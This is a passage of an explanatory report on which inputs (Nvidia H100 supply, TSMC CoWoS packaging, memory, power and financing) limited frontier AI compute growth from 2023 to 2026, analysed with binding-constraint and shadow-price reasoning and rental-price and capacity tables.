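# Which inputs limited frontier AI scaling from 2023 to 2026

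## How to tell which input is limiting AI growth

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time, and a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between 2023 and 2026, these frontier labs wanted more computing power, or compute, than they could get, both to train new models and to run finished ones for users. The usual explanation changed almost every year. In 2023 it was a shortage of one chip, Nvidia's H100. Attention then moved to the factory step that joins chips to memory, the memory itself, electricity, and the few researchers who know how to train such models, and by autumn 2026 it had moved to credit.

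Some of these explanations held for one year or one company but not the next. Working out which one applies in a given case requires an outline of how the hardware is made and one idea from economics.

### From silicon to a working data centre

Compute comes from AI accelerators, chips that specialise in doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design them, and TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, produces nearly all of them. TSMC cuts the calculating part of each chip, called the logic, from silicon discs called logic wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, in a packaging process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Each accelerator needs logic, memory and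 packaging, so production grows only as fast as the slowest of the three, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the industry's output and spending, and it is the source of much of what outsiders know about this supply chain.

A packaged chip still has to go into a server, alongside networking and cooling equipment, and the server has to go into a building with electricity. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load. By the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A large power station produces about one gigawatt. Servers and networking are the least documented part of the chain. Epoch AI leaves them out of its component estimates, so a shortage there could easily go unnoticed.

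Researchers design the models and choose which experiments deserve the compute. They need chips to run those experiments, and labs need researchers to use the chips well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that when Meta tried to hire top researchers in 2025, it offered enormous pay and also promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

Every stage of the AI supply chain needs money. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies, which buy the chips and put up the buildings. Where leading AI companies' spending can be broken down, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to overtake the cash from their operations within months. Further up the supply chain, customers reportedly offered to pay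 for SK Hynix's new production lines, and even for the lithography machines inside them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Paying for a new memory line adds to supply in a later year, while renting a data centre that already exists only changes who uses it.

### Binding constraints and shadow prices

Economists call an input a binding constraint when a shortage of it limits total output, so that adding more of any other input does not increase output. An input's shadow price is the extra output that one more unit of it would allow. The shadow price is zero for an input that is not binding.

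Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that in a given year the industry has enough packaging for 100 units of compute, enough memory for 80 and enough power for 60. Every working unit needs all three, so:

working units = min(100, 80, 60) = 60

Power is the binding constraint. One more unit of power gives one more working unit, so its shadow price is 1, while the shadow prices of packaging and memory are 0. If TSMC doubled its packaging capacity, the total would stay at 60. The total would also stay at 60 if every company's budget doubled but nobody could add power within the year. The companies would bid up the price of the same electricity until enough of them dropped out, so the extra money would affect only who gets the power.

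Suppose instead that 30 more units of power become available, so there is enough power for 90. The total rises only to 80, because memory is now binding. Memory's shadow price has gone from 0 to 1, even though its supply hasn't changed.

The use of this idea for diagnosis comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments of poor countries should stop working through long lists of reforms and look for the obstacle that reduces growth the most. In their model, each obstacle is a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the person doing it. Each gap has a multiplier, λ, which measures the direct gain in welfare from narrowing that gap slightly. Where there is no gap, λ is zero. A big distortion can also have a small λ. For example, a heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little harm in a country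 where firms see nothing worth borrowing for. Similarly, the most dramatic shortage in AI may not be the one that limits overall growth.

AI hardware inputs combine in nearly fixed proportions for at least a year or two, so a shortage of one input limits output more than it would in a national economy. Over longer periods, engineers can design around a scarce part, and shadow prices then fall between the 0 and 1 in the example.

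Companies buy the inputs at different times, which makes it harder to tell which one is limiting growth. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and that memory and packaging are added about eight weeks before the sale. Installation takes additional time. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, reported that it took about three months in May 2025 and a matter of weeks by the end of that year. Companies sign contracts for whole data centres years before any of these steps.

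If the buyers in the same example order their chips a year before the buildings open, memory still limits the order to 80 chips. The buildings open with enough power for 60, so 20 go into storage. At that point, a chip buyer who blames memory and a data-centre manager who blames electricity are both right, because memory limited how many chips were made and power limited how many were switched on. The next year brings power for another 110 chips, while the factories again deliver 80. With the 20 from storage, 100 more chips start work, power for 10 goes unused, and chips are now the limit. The power shortage delayed the use of 20 chips by a year.

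The effect of money also depends on the time period. Within a year, a larger budget may only buy a company a bigger share of the existing supply. Over three years, it can pay for new factories and power plants, so a company that could not overcome a shortage in 2024 by spending more might have avoided it by ordering more in 2022.

The input that limits one firm can also differ from the one that limits its industry. In the example, power limits the industry, but a lab that uses 10 of the 60 units can double its compute by outbidding others for 10 more, so its own limit is money. OpenAI was in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates, more tentatively than in most of its work, that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in that year. OpenAI still used only 10% to 15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the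 five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half, so there was still plenty to win from other users. Labs can't outgrow the world's supply indefinitely, however. If two labs with a fifth of the total kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years, and the world's supply would then limit them too.

Chip components also differ in how easily AI companies can get more of them. The four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Makers of phones, PCs and networking chips wanted the same wafers, and an AI chip designer could outbid them. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer constraint" than packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging and HBM already go almost entirely to AI, so the AI industry as a whole can get more only when someone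 builds more capacity.

### Six tests for a binding constraint

Nobody can observe a shadow price directly, so analysts have to infer which input is limiting growth from its symptoms. Hausmann and colleagues show how by comparing Brazil and El Salvador, which both had low savings and disappointing growth. They reasoned that if a lack of savings was holding a country back, borrowing there should be expensive. Brazil's real overnight interest rate passed 30% in the late 1990s, and its growth rose and fell with its access to foreign money. El Salvador had some of the lowest rates in the region, and its banks had more cash than local borrowers wanted, so they were lending it to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, investment did not rise. The shortage of savings was therefore limiting growth only in Brazil.

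Six signs suggest that a hardware input is limiting AI growth, though each can mislead: its price is rising, lead times (the wait between order and delivery) are long, sellers turn away willing buyers, the inputs used alongside it sit idle, companies pay for expensive workarounds, and output rises when supply of the input expands.

Price is the easiest sign to check, provided the comparison is like for like. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its 2016 predecessor, the P100, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The hourly rent for accelerators is a better sign of scarcity. It rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which shows that compute as a whole was scarce but not which input caused the shortage. Prices can also stay flat during a shortage if a supplier prefers to ration its regular customers rather than charge them more.

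Long lead times were the main evidence in 2023 that chips were limiting AI growth, as buyers waited months for H100s. But some equipment takes years to build in any market, so a long wait is evidence of a limit only if it is longer than normal for that input and longer than the wait for everything else the buyer needs.

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes two cases of buyers being turned away in spring 2026. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began to close its video service, Sora, while developers flocked to its coding assistant. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence than it looks because those subscribers paid a flat rate, so running out of their allowance doesn't show that they would pay what the extra compute is worth.

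Unused equipment is stronger evidence that another input is scarce, since companies do not like to leave expensive equipment idle. The best-known example is Microsoft, which had chips but no powered buildings to put them in. But equipment can sit unused for other reasons. Nvidia reportedly had around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably holding them for Chinese customers until exports were approved. If so, the stockpile is evidence about trade policy, not the supply of electricity.

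The amount a company spends on a workaround for a shortage roughly indicates what it would pay for one more unit of the scarce input. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent a data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, possibly at a large premium, and SK Hynix received offers to pay for its factory equipment. Such deals show what the input was worth to one desperate buyer, which may be well above its value to the industry.

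The last test is the most persuasive. If an input was binding, more of it should raise output, and another input should soon become the constraint. Hausmann and colleagues saw this in the Dominican Republic, which got around its main constraint with modest reforms, grew quickly for over a decade, and then had a banking crisis as its weak institutions began to matter. Epoch AI describes a similar shift in chip production, where the packaging shortage eased as TSMC expanded capacity through 2025, and memory supply then tightened. This test works only in hindsight, and because every input to AI is expanding at once, it can be hard to tell which expansion raised output.

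One possible objection to using six tests is that at least one will always come up positive. Mercer-Blackman makes a similar complaint in *Constraints to growth* about development banks' use of the method, arguing that in practice almost any problem can pass for a major constraint in some context. The best protection is to compare inputs. Santos and Hani, who apply the method to workers' skills in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, insist that an input can be judged binding only relative to the others. Evidence that memory was scarce in 2025 therefore does little to show that it was the limiting input until we also check whether power was scarcer.

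### Weak spots in the evidence

Most public statements about shortages come from people with something to sell. A supplier that announces scarcity gives its customers a reason to sign early and pay more. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the mismatch between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. That may well have been true, but Micron also stood to benefit from saying it. Similarly, an AI company raising money for compute would want investors to believe it could grow faster with more compute.

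Order books can also overstate demand. A buyer who expects to receive half of what it orders has reason to order double, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Demand then looks largest at the height of a shortage, and part of it disappears when supply improves. Stockpiling has a similar effect, although the purchases are real. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM supply went to buyers other than the four big US designers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* links this to reports of Chinese companies buying ahead of export controls.

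The term "sold out" can also mislead. It means that customers have contracted for all of a supplier's planned output, which can happen even when every customer has as much as they want. Unsold stock doesn't prove that buyers have enough, because it may be stock that nobody is legally allowed to buy.

Independent estimates give some evidence of which input is limiting growth. Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks of 2025 because it found that four designers took over 90% of each, against about 12% of advanced logic. However, these shares would be high in a shortage or a glut, because AI chips are almost the only use for packaging and memory of this kind. Unused capacity would distinguish the two, but Epoch AI cannot separate it from stockpiles, untracked buyers and its own errors. Its assumptions about timing are also rough. Different documents give lags of 10,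 12 and 16 weeks between logic wafer and sale, so the annual totals are more reliable than the figures for any single quarter.

### How fast compute grew anyway

Compute grew through all these shortages at a rate few industries have matched. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures cover new chips, not all chips in use. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

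OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives the company's power capacity and annualised revenue for three years. Epoch AI has converted the power capacity into an equivalent number of H100 chips, which also accounts for improvements in the hardware.

| Year | Power capacity | H100 equivalents (Epoch AI) | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 100,000 | $2 billion |
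| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 400,000 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million | over $20 billion |

Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reads the table as proof that compute was limiting the company's growth, and writes that more of it would have brought in customers faster. The numbers are equally consistent with the opposite explanation, in which revenue and investors' enthusiasm came first and paid for the compute.

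An input can limit growth even when growth is fast. If the scarcest input grows 2.5-fold in a year, the total can also grow 2.5-fold and still fall far short of demand. The drop from sixfold growth also does not show that shortages got worse, because 2023 was an unusual year in which sales rose sharply from a low base after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Comparing supply with demand is a better test, but the evidence is limited. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to process them was growing 3.4-fold. But by the same estimates, Nvidia's newest chips alone could have handled all the world's traffic at the time if requests were short or of medium length. Shortages were most likely for long requests, such as those of AI agents that work through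 a large body of code. However, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents had grown far faster than raw compute, which rose 2.6-fold.

A shortage of training data reduces how much each unit of compute improves a model, but it does not stop anyone from making chips or connecting buildings to the grid. In the example above, there would still be 60 working units, but each would improve the model less. Data was growing more slowly than compute. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), citing Stanford's 2025 AI Index, reports that datasets for language models double every eight months. In late 2024, several news organisations also reported that new models at the leading labs were improving less than their developers had hoped, and a lack of fresh, high-quality text was one suspected cause.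 Such a shortage could have limited total compute only by making companies want less of it, and labs would then have turned down capacity they could have had. OpenAI instead tripled its capacity again in 2025.

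## The H100 shortage of 2023 and its easing in 2024

Nvidia's H100 reached cloud customers in March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT. Companies that wanted to build their own chatbots needed GPUs, and the H100 was the best one on sale. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), the H100 ran finished models about 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, and trained new ones about 2.3 times as fast, for 1.5 to 2 times the cost. By September, an executive quoted in The Business Standard's *AI chip crunch* expected new orders to arrive in mid-2024 or later.

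### Who wanted how many

Pascal spoke to cloud executives, founders and engineers in the summer of 2023 and estimated how many H100s each large buyer wanted.

| Buyer | H100s wanted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, a start-up lab | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or possibly 100,000 or more |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, for their clouds | 30,000 each |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other young cloud companies | 100,000 together |
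| Anthropic, Mistral, Character and Helsing | 10,000 each |

Pascal put the total at about 432,000 chips, or $15 billion at roughly $35,000 each, and described the figures as "total ballparks and guessing". The rows add up to 432,000 with the higher figure for Meta and 357,000 with the lower one. Some chips are also counted twice, because OpenAI, Inflection, Anthropic and Character rented from clouds on the same list. Without those four labs, the total is between 265,000 and 340,000.

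Even 265,000 H100s was a long queue, worth more than twice the $4.3 billion that Nvidia's whole data-centre business took in between February and April 2023. But Nvidia was expanding quickly. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* gives data-centre revenue, including networking equipment, of $18.4 billion for the three months to January 2024, which is more than the value of Pascal's entire list. Without new buyers, the queue would have cleared by then.

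Most buyers wanted servers with eight H100s. One from a maker such as Dell or Supermicro cost $300,000 to $380,000, and Nvidia's own version cost $460,000, including $100,000 for a compulsory support contract. Servers with four H100s arrived quickly, but few buyers wanted them. H100s were also hard to rent. Pascal's contacts reported that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had effectively run out for anyone who needed hundreds or thousands of them, and that Amazon was close to running out. Microsoft's own employees had to queue for GPUs.

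According to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, Google said it could still meet nearly all its cloud customers' demand because it had its own chips, called TPUs. The shortage was therefore worst for Nvidia's chips. Switching to other chips was risky because most AI developers had written their software for Nvidia's. One cloud executive asked who would gamble almost $300 million on 10,000 AMD GPUs. AMD might not have been able to supply that many, because Nvidia had taken so much of TSMC's capacity for packaging, the step that was limiting H100 production.

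Other inputs seem to have been easier to get. Pascal put electricity at 5% to 8% of the cost of running a cluster, and a cloud executive described existing data-centre infrastructure as quite cheap to rent. That small share doesn't prove electricity was plentiful, but nobody Pascal quotes called it an obstacle. A New York Times report quoted by OODA Loop (2023) found that technology companies were more desperate for GPUs than for money or engineers.

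### What OpenAI postponed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the effect on the company's products to about 20 developers at a private meeting in London in May 2023. One of them, Raza Habib, published an account, which came down at OpenAI's request, as Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reported. Copies survived. In *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, Habib lists what OpenAI had put off for lack of GPUs:

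- a version of its GPT-4 model that could take in 32,000 tokens at a time, when most customers had 8,000
- wider access to fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a customer's own data
- private copies of a model for customers willing to commit $100,000
- image input for GPT-4, which would have to wait until 2024

The shortage also made OpenAI's existing services slow and unreliable. Engineering work could have made up for some of the missing chips. Fine-tuning, for example, used so much compute partly because OpenAI had not yet adopted newer methods that train only a small number of a model's weights.

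Habib's account is second-hand, but OpenAI's behaviour that November supports it. The Decoder (2023) reported that the company stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers because it lacked GPU capacity, and reopened sign-ups about a month later. Companies seldom turn away paying customers just to appear short of capacity. But the subscription had a flat price, like Anthropic's in 2026, so the freeze doesn't show what extra capacity was worth.

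### How Nvidia chose its customers

Nvidia responded to the shortage partly by raising its prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 63.3% to 76.0% in the year to January 2024, although Nvidia attributes some of the gain to favourable component costs. But Pascal found that prices were still too low to bring demand down to supply, so Nvidia had to decide who would get the chips.

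Rental prices indicate how much more the chips were worth than they cost. Cheah's *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 history of the rental market, puts the cost of installing an H100 at about $50,000. At the early rate of $4.70 an hour, a chip in constant use earned about $41,000 a year before electricity costs, recovering the installation cost in about 15 months. At the $8 an hour that some desperate founders later paid, this took less than nine months. Most of the profit went to the companies that Nvidia had chosen to supply.

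Nvidia had reasons to ration H100s rather than charge customers more. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, points out that customers who thought they were being treated unfairly might order more than they needed, or turn to AMD. Rationing also let Nvidia help customers it wanted to see grow. Pascal estimated that CoreWeave, one of the young cloud companies known as neoclouds, had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s when Google Cloud had about 25,000. Futuriom's *Startup Profile* (2023) says Nvidia favoured CoreWeave because, unlike Amazon and Google, it did not plan to make its own chips. Nvidia was also an investor in CoreWeave. Pascal calls the idea that Nvidia penalised its competitors speculation.

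Nvidia's allocations also depended on who would use the chips. According to Pascal, a cloud company that requested 10,000 H100s for a particular lab could get them on top of its normal allocation if Nvidia liked the lab.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's allocation of chips more neutrally to investors in February 2024. "We allocate fairly," he said, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. He added that Nvidia tried not to send chips to data centres that were not ready for them. Under that policy, if one customer's data centre was late, Nvidia could send the chips to another customer, and no pile of unused H100s would appear. A lack of such piles in 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that every buyer had enough data centres with power.

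Money therefore helped buyers get chips but did not guarantee them. According to Pascal, Nvidia gave larger allocations to customers who placed bigger orders, paid more in advance and looked unlikely to default. In the rental market, cloud companies pressed start-ups to sign for three to five years at more than $4 an hour and to pay at least half the total upfront. Some agreed because it put them first in line for a new cluster.

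Others relied on contacts. "Because there is a shortage, it's about who you know," the head of the start-up Lamini said in *The AI Boom Runs on Chips but Their Supply Trails Demand*. Jean Paoli of Docugami, another start-up, called everyone he knew in the industry and applied for a government grant that came with access to chips, while two of his scientists used old video-game chips. Index Ventures arranged for Oracle to provide H100s and A100s to the youngest companies in its portfolio at no cost to them, according to a New York Times story in the Deccan Herald. *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* (Palazzolo, 2023) reported that by December venture capitalists were offering GPUs to persuade start-ups to take their money.

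This bidding mostly changed who had H100s in 2023 rather than increasing the supply, although by January 2024 Nvidia had $5 billion in prepaid agreements for future supply. Money also limited who could train the largest models. The 22,000 H100s that Inflection wanted would have cost about $770 million at Pascal's price, which few start-ups could have paid even if Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips.

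### Shorter waits in early 2024

At the worst point in 2023, buyers waited 8 to 11 months for H100s. By February 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Klotz (2024) reported in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* that the head of Dell in Taiwan put the wait at 8 to 12 weeks that spring. One of Pascal's contacts had estimated that an H100 took six months to make. If that is right, customers who waited 12 weeks were getting chips that Nvidia had started making before they ordered, and the long backlog of orders had cleared.

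In February 2024, some companies that had stocked up on H100s were reselling them or cutting their orders, because unused chips were expensive to keep and the big clouds had H100s to rent again. A cloud executive had warned Pascal the previous summer that scarcity was making companies hoard GPUs, which made the scarcity worse. The resales suggest that the executive was right, and that some of the chips OpenAI went without in 2023 had gone to companies that bought them as insurance.

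In February 2024, Nvidia's finance chief also said that the supply of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, was improving, according to AllMind's *NVDA Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. Nvidia had also reduced its purchase commitments to suppliers because some components were arriving sooner. These statements are more convincing than most because a supplier gains little by announcing that its product is easier to get. The H100's purchase price still did not drop much, which TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) attributed to total demand still being higher than supply.

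### Hourly rents and contract rents

H100 rental prices fell, but the commonly cited drop from $8 an hour in 2023 to $2 in late 2024 compares prices for different things. The $8 price was close to the most that anyone paid during the shortage, while the $2 price was for small groups of GPUs, often resold by companies that had reserved more than they could use. In August 2024, a renter willing to bid at auction for a few days or weeks could pay as little as $1 an hour.

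SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market, separates on-demand rents, for GPUs taken by the hour with no commitment, from rents on one-year contracts. These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
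| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | – | $2.50–3.10 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |

The composite index mixes market prices with survey results and gives extra weight to the largest clouds, which charge more. The midpoint of the one-year range fell by about a third between the first half of 2023 and the end of 2024, from $3.05 to $2.00. The popular comparison of $8 with $2 implies a fall of three-quarters.

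On-demand and contract rents also behave differently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers set an on-demand price and rarely change it, so a change in demand first affects how many of their GPUs are in use. Buyers negotiate contract prices privately, and most of the rental business is on contracts of six months or longer. The contract column is the better guide to what companies that train models pay for compute.

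Contract prices barely moved during 2023, the worst year of the shortage. The H100 was new, so there was no earlier price from which to judge how much of the rent was due to scarcity. Cheah recalls much higher contract prices that year than SemiAnalysis reports, at more than $4 an hour for three to five years. The difference may be in who was paying, since Cheah describes start-ups in a hurry, whereas SemiAnalysis reports only the middle half of the prices in its survey.

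Rents fell in 2024 partly because Nvidia made more H100s and orders from 2023 arrived. Demand from smaller companies also weakened once developers such as Meta had released capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Training a model from scratch took at least 16 servers, but fine-tuning an existing model usually took four or fewer, and often a single server. Some start-ups had paid in advance for large clusters that they no longer needed by the time the clusters were ready. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still wanted 16 servers or more for training.

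### Single chips and large clusters

The easing helped the biggest labs much less. Tom's Hardware and Klotz reported in 2024 that companies training their own large models, such as OpenAI, were still short of H100s because they needed tens or hundreds of thousands. They could not fill the gap from the resale market, because separate chips are not equivalent to a large connected cluster with the same number of chips.

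Labs split the training of a large model across thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange results after every step before starting the next. One faulty chip can stop the whole run, and a slow connection delays every GPU. Labs therefore looked for clusters with InfiniBand, a fast type of network that Nvidia sells. One of Google's H100 services had half the network speed of its main competitors, and *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) found that this made training 10% to 20% less efficient, depending on the model.

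By March 2025 more than 100 companies were renting out GPUs. Patel and colleagues thought only five of them could reliably run clusters of 10,000 or more: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Most of the underused clusters on the resale market had 64 to 512 GPUs. Twenty of the largest would together contain enough H100s for a 10,000-GPU training run, but they would be in different buildings with no fast network between them. Cheah expected big clusters to keep renting for at least $2.90 an hour per GPU while small ones went for about $2.

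The difference matters less for running a finished model, which often fits on a single server. A lab could in principle have served its users from scattered H100s and kept its large clusters for training. That would have helped OpenAI, since Altman said in 2023 that if he had to choose, he would take more capacity for running models over more for training. But the surplus could have relieved the big labs only a little, because they would have had to copy their most valuable models onto other companies' machines, and many of the smaller clouds lacked even basic security certificates.

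OpenAI continued to report a shortage. In October 2024, when small renters were paying about $2 an hour for an H100, Altman said in an online Q&A that a lack of computing capacity was slowing OpenAI's releases, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he said OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but could not offer them because it lacked capacity. Altman was also planning to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

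Microsoft's spending is better evidence of a shortage, because a company with spare capacity would not have needed to rent so many GPUs. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reported that Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's compute at the time, was paying neoclouds about $200 million a month for GPUs despite having its own data centres. That would have rented more than 100,000 H100s at the one-year contract prices of the time.

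### Demand moves to Blackwell

By late 2024 the big labs were also planning around Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had begun delivering Blackwell to OpenAI and had sold out of it for the coming year. Patel and colleagues attribute part of the fall in H100 rents in late 2024 to buyers shifting their attention to Blackwell. According to Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Microsoft had installed tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs by May 2025 and was expected to reach hundreds of thousands, with OpenAI as a main customer.

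A new generation of chips can lower the rental price of older ones even while compute is scarce, because renters compare the cost of getting the same work done. Patel and colleagues calculate that if a GB200, a Blackwell product, rented for $2.20 an hour, an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 to be equally good value. In March 2025 Huang, who was then selling Blackwell, joked that once it was shipping in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away". A year earlier, when Nvidia still had Hopper chips to sell, he had played down the worry that new chips would soon make them obsolete. The Stack reported his argument that customers who had built only 5% of what they needed would feel differently about this from those who had built 95%.

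H100 rents never fell as far as $0.98 an hour. The middle of the one-year range fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, about a year after Blackwell began shipping, and then began to rise. If Blackwell chips had been plentiful at $2.20 an hour, few people would have paid $1.70 for an H100. People did pay it, which suggests that the new chips were still too scarce or too expensive to replace the old ones.

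## Packaging and logic wafers at TSMC, 2023 to 2026

How many H100s Nvidia could sell in 2023, and how many Blackwell chips later, depended on how many logic chips TSMC could make and package with memory. In 2023 TSMC could make more logic chips than it could package. By 2026 it was short of capacity for both making and packaging them.

### How CoWoS joins logic to memory

An accelerator can calculate only as fast as data reaches it from memory, and the data rate depends largely on how many wires connect the two. Each HBM stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines, and the chip has five working stacks, so it needs more than 5,000 connections for data alone.

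Ordinary packaging attaches a chip to a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that connects it to the rest of the server. The copper wires in a substrate are too wide for thousands of them to fit between a processor and its memory. CoWoS puts a thin layer of silicon, called an interposer, between the chips and the substrate. TSMC makes interposers with chipmaking equipment, so their wires can be much finer. The wires are also short because the processor and memory sit side by side.

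The work goes in this order:

1. TSMC tests a finished logic wafer and cuts it into separate chips, which takes one to four weeks.
2. It makes interposers on another silicon wafer and mounts the logic and the HBM stacks on them.
3. It cuts up this second wafer and fixes each piece to a substrate.
4. The package goes through final assembly and testing.

Epoch AI estimates that steps 2 to 4 take about eight weeks. The memory has to arrive before step 2, and a packaging failure wastes both the logic and the memory. With the version of CoWoS that TSMC used for the H100, 95% to 99% of packages worked. Blackwell combines two large logic chips in one package and needed a newer version, CoWoS-L. More of those packages failed at first, but a change to one of the masks (the stencils for printing circuits) largely fixed the problem in late 2024.

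Packages are also getting bigger, so fewer fit on each wafer. As a result, the number of accelerators grows more slowly than packaging capacity, which analysts measure in wafers per month.

### TSMC's changing forecasts for packaging

In July 2023 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company could make enough wafers for AI chips but did not have enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet all of its customers' needs. He expected the shortage to ease during 2024, probably towards the end of the year (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity that year.

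The rest of TSMC's results that quarter support Wei's account. Demand for other kinds of chips had slumped, and TSMC expected its revenue to fall by about 10% in 2023. Its profit margin had dropped partly because its factories were less busy. So TSMC had idle wafer-making equipment while customers queued for packaging, which is fairly good evidence that packaging was the binding constraint. TSMC did not say how much of the idle equipment could have made H100s.

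TSMC was not short of money either. It held $48 billion in cash and securities, and expected its capital spending to be near the bottom of a planned range of $32 billion to $36 billion. Wei said that TSMC was adding CoWoS capacity as quickly as possible, but the company was cautious about how long the AI boom would last. Mark Liu, then its chairman, warned against projecting a "short-term frenzy" into the future. AI processors brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue, and the company forecast that their share would reach a low-teens percentage within five years. TSMC (2026) reported that AI accelerators alone brought in a high-teens percentage in 2025, two years after the forecast.

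TSMC soon pushed back its date for the end of the shortage. On a 2024 call, Wei expected supply to stay tight until 2025, with some relief possible in 2026, according to LongPort's *TSMC Conference Call*. TSMC now planned to at least double its CoWoS capacity in 2025 as well as in 2024. That October, it still expected demand to exceed supply, btarunr reported in *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*.

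TSMC does not publish its monthly packaging capacity. These are industry analysts' estimates, which Epoch AI collected, with growth calculated from the middle of each range:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

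If these estimates are right, TSMC roughly kept its promises to expand, and capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years. It missed its target date for meeting demand because customers' orders also kept growing.

### Who used the packaging

Epoch AI's component data, released in May 2026, cover the use of this capacity by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. The data group other designers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, with any unused capacity under "Other".

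Epoch AI starts from its estimates of how many accelerators each of the four companies sold. It adds chips that they had made but not sold, including some that US export rules had blocked. It then works out how much packaging those chips needed:

CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

Finally, it divides the result by an estimate of TSMC's total output, which it gets by drawing a straight line between the year-end figures above. The results are fairly close to other analysts' estimates. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000.

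| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS output |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 83% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 86% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% |
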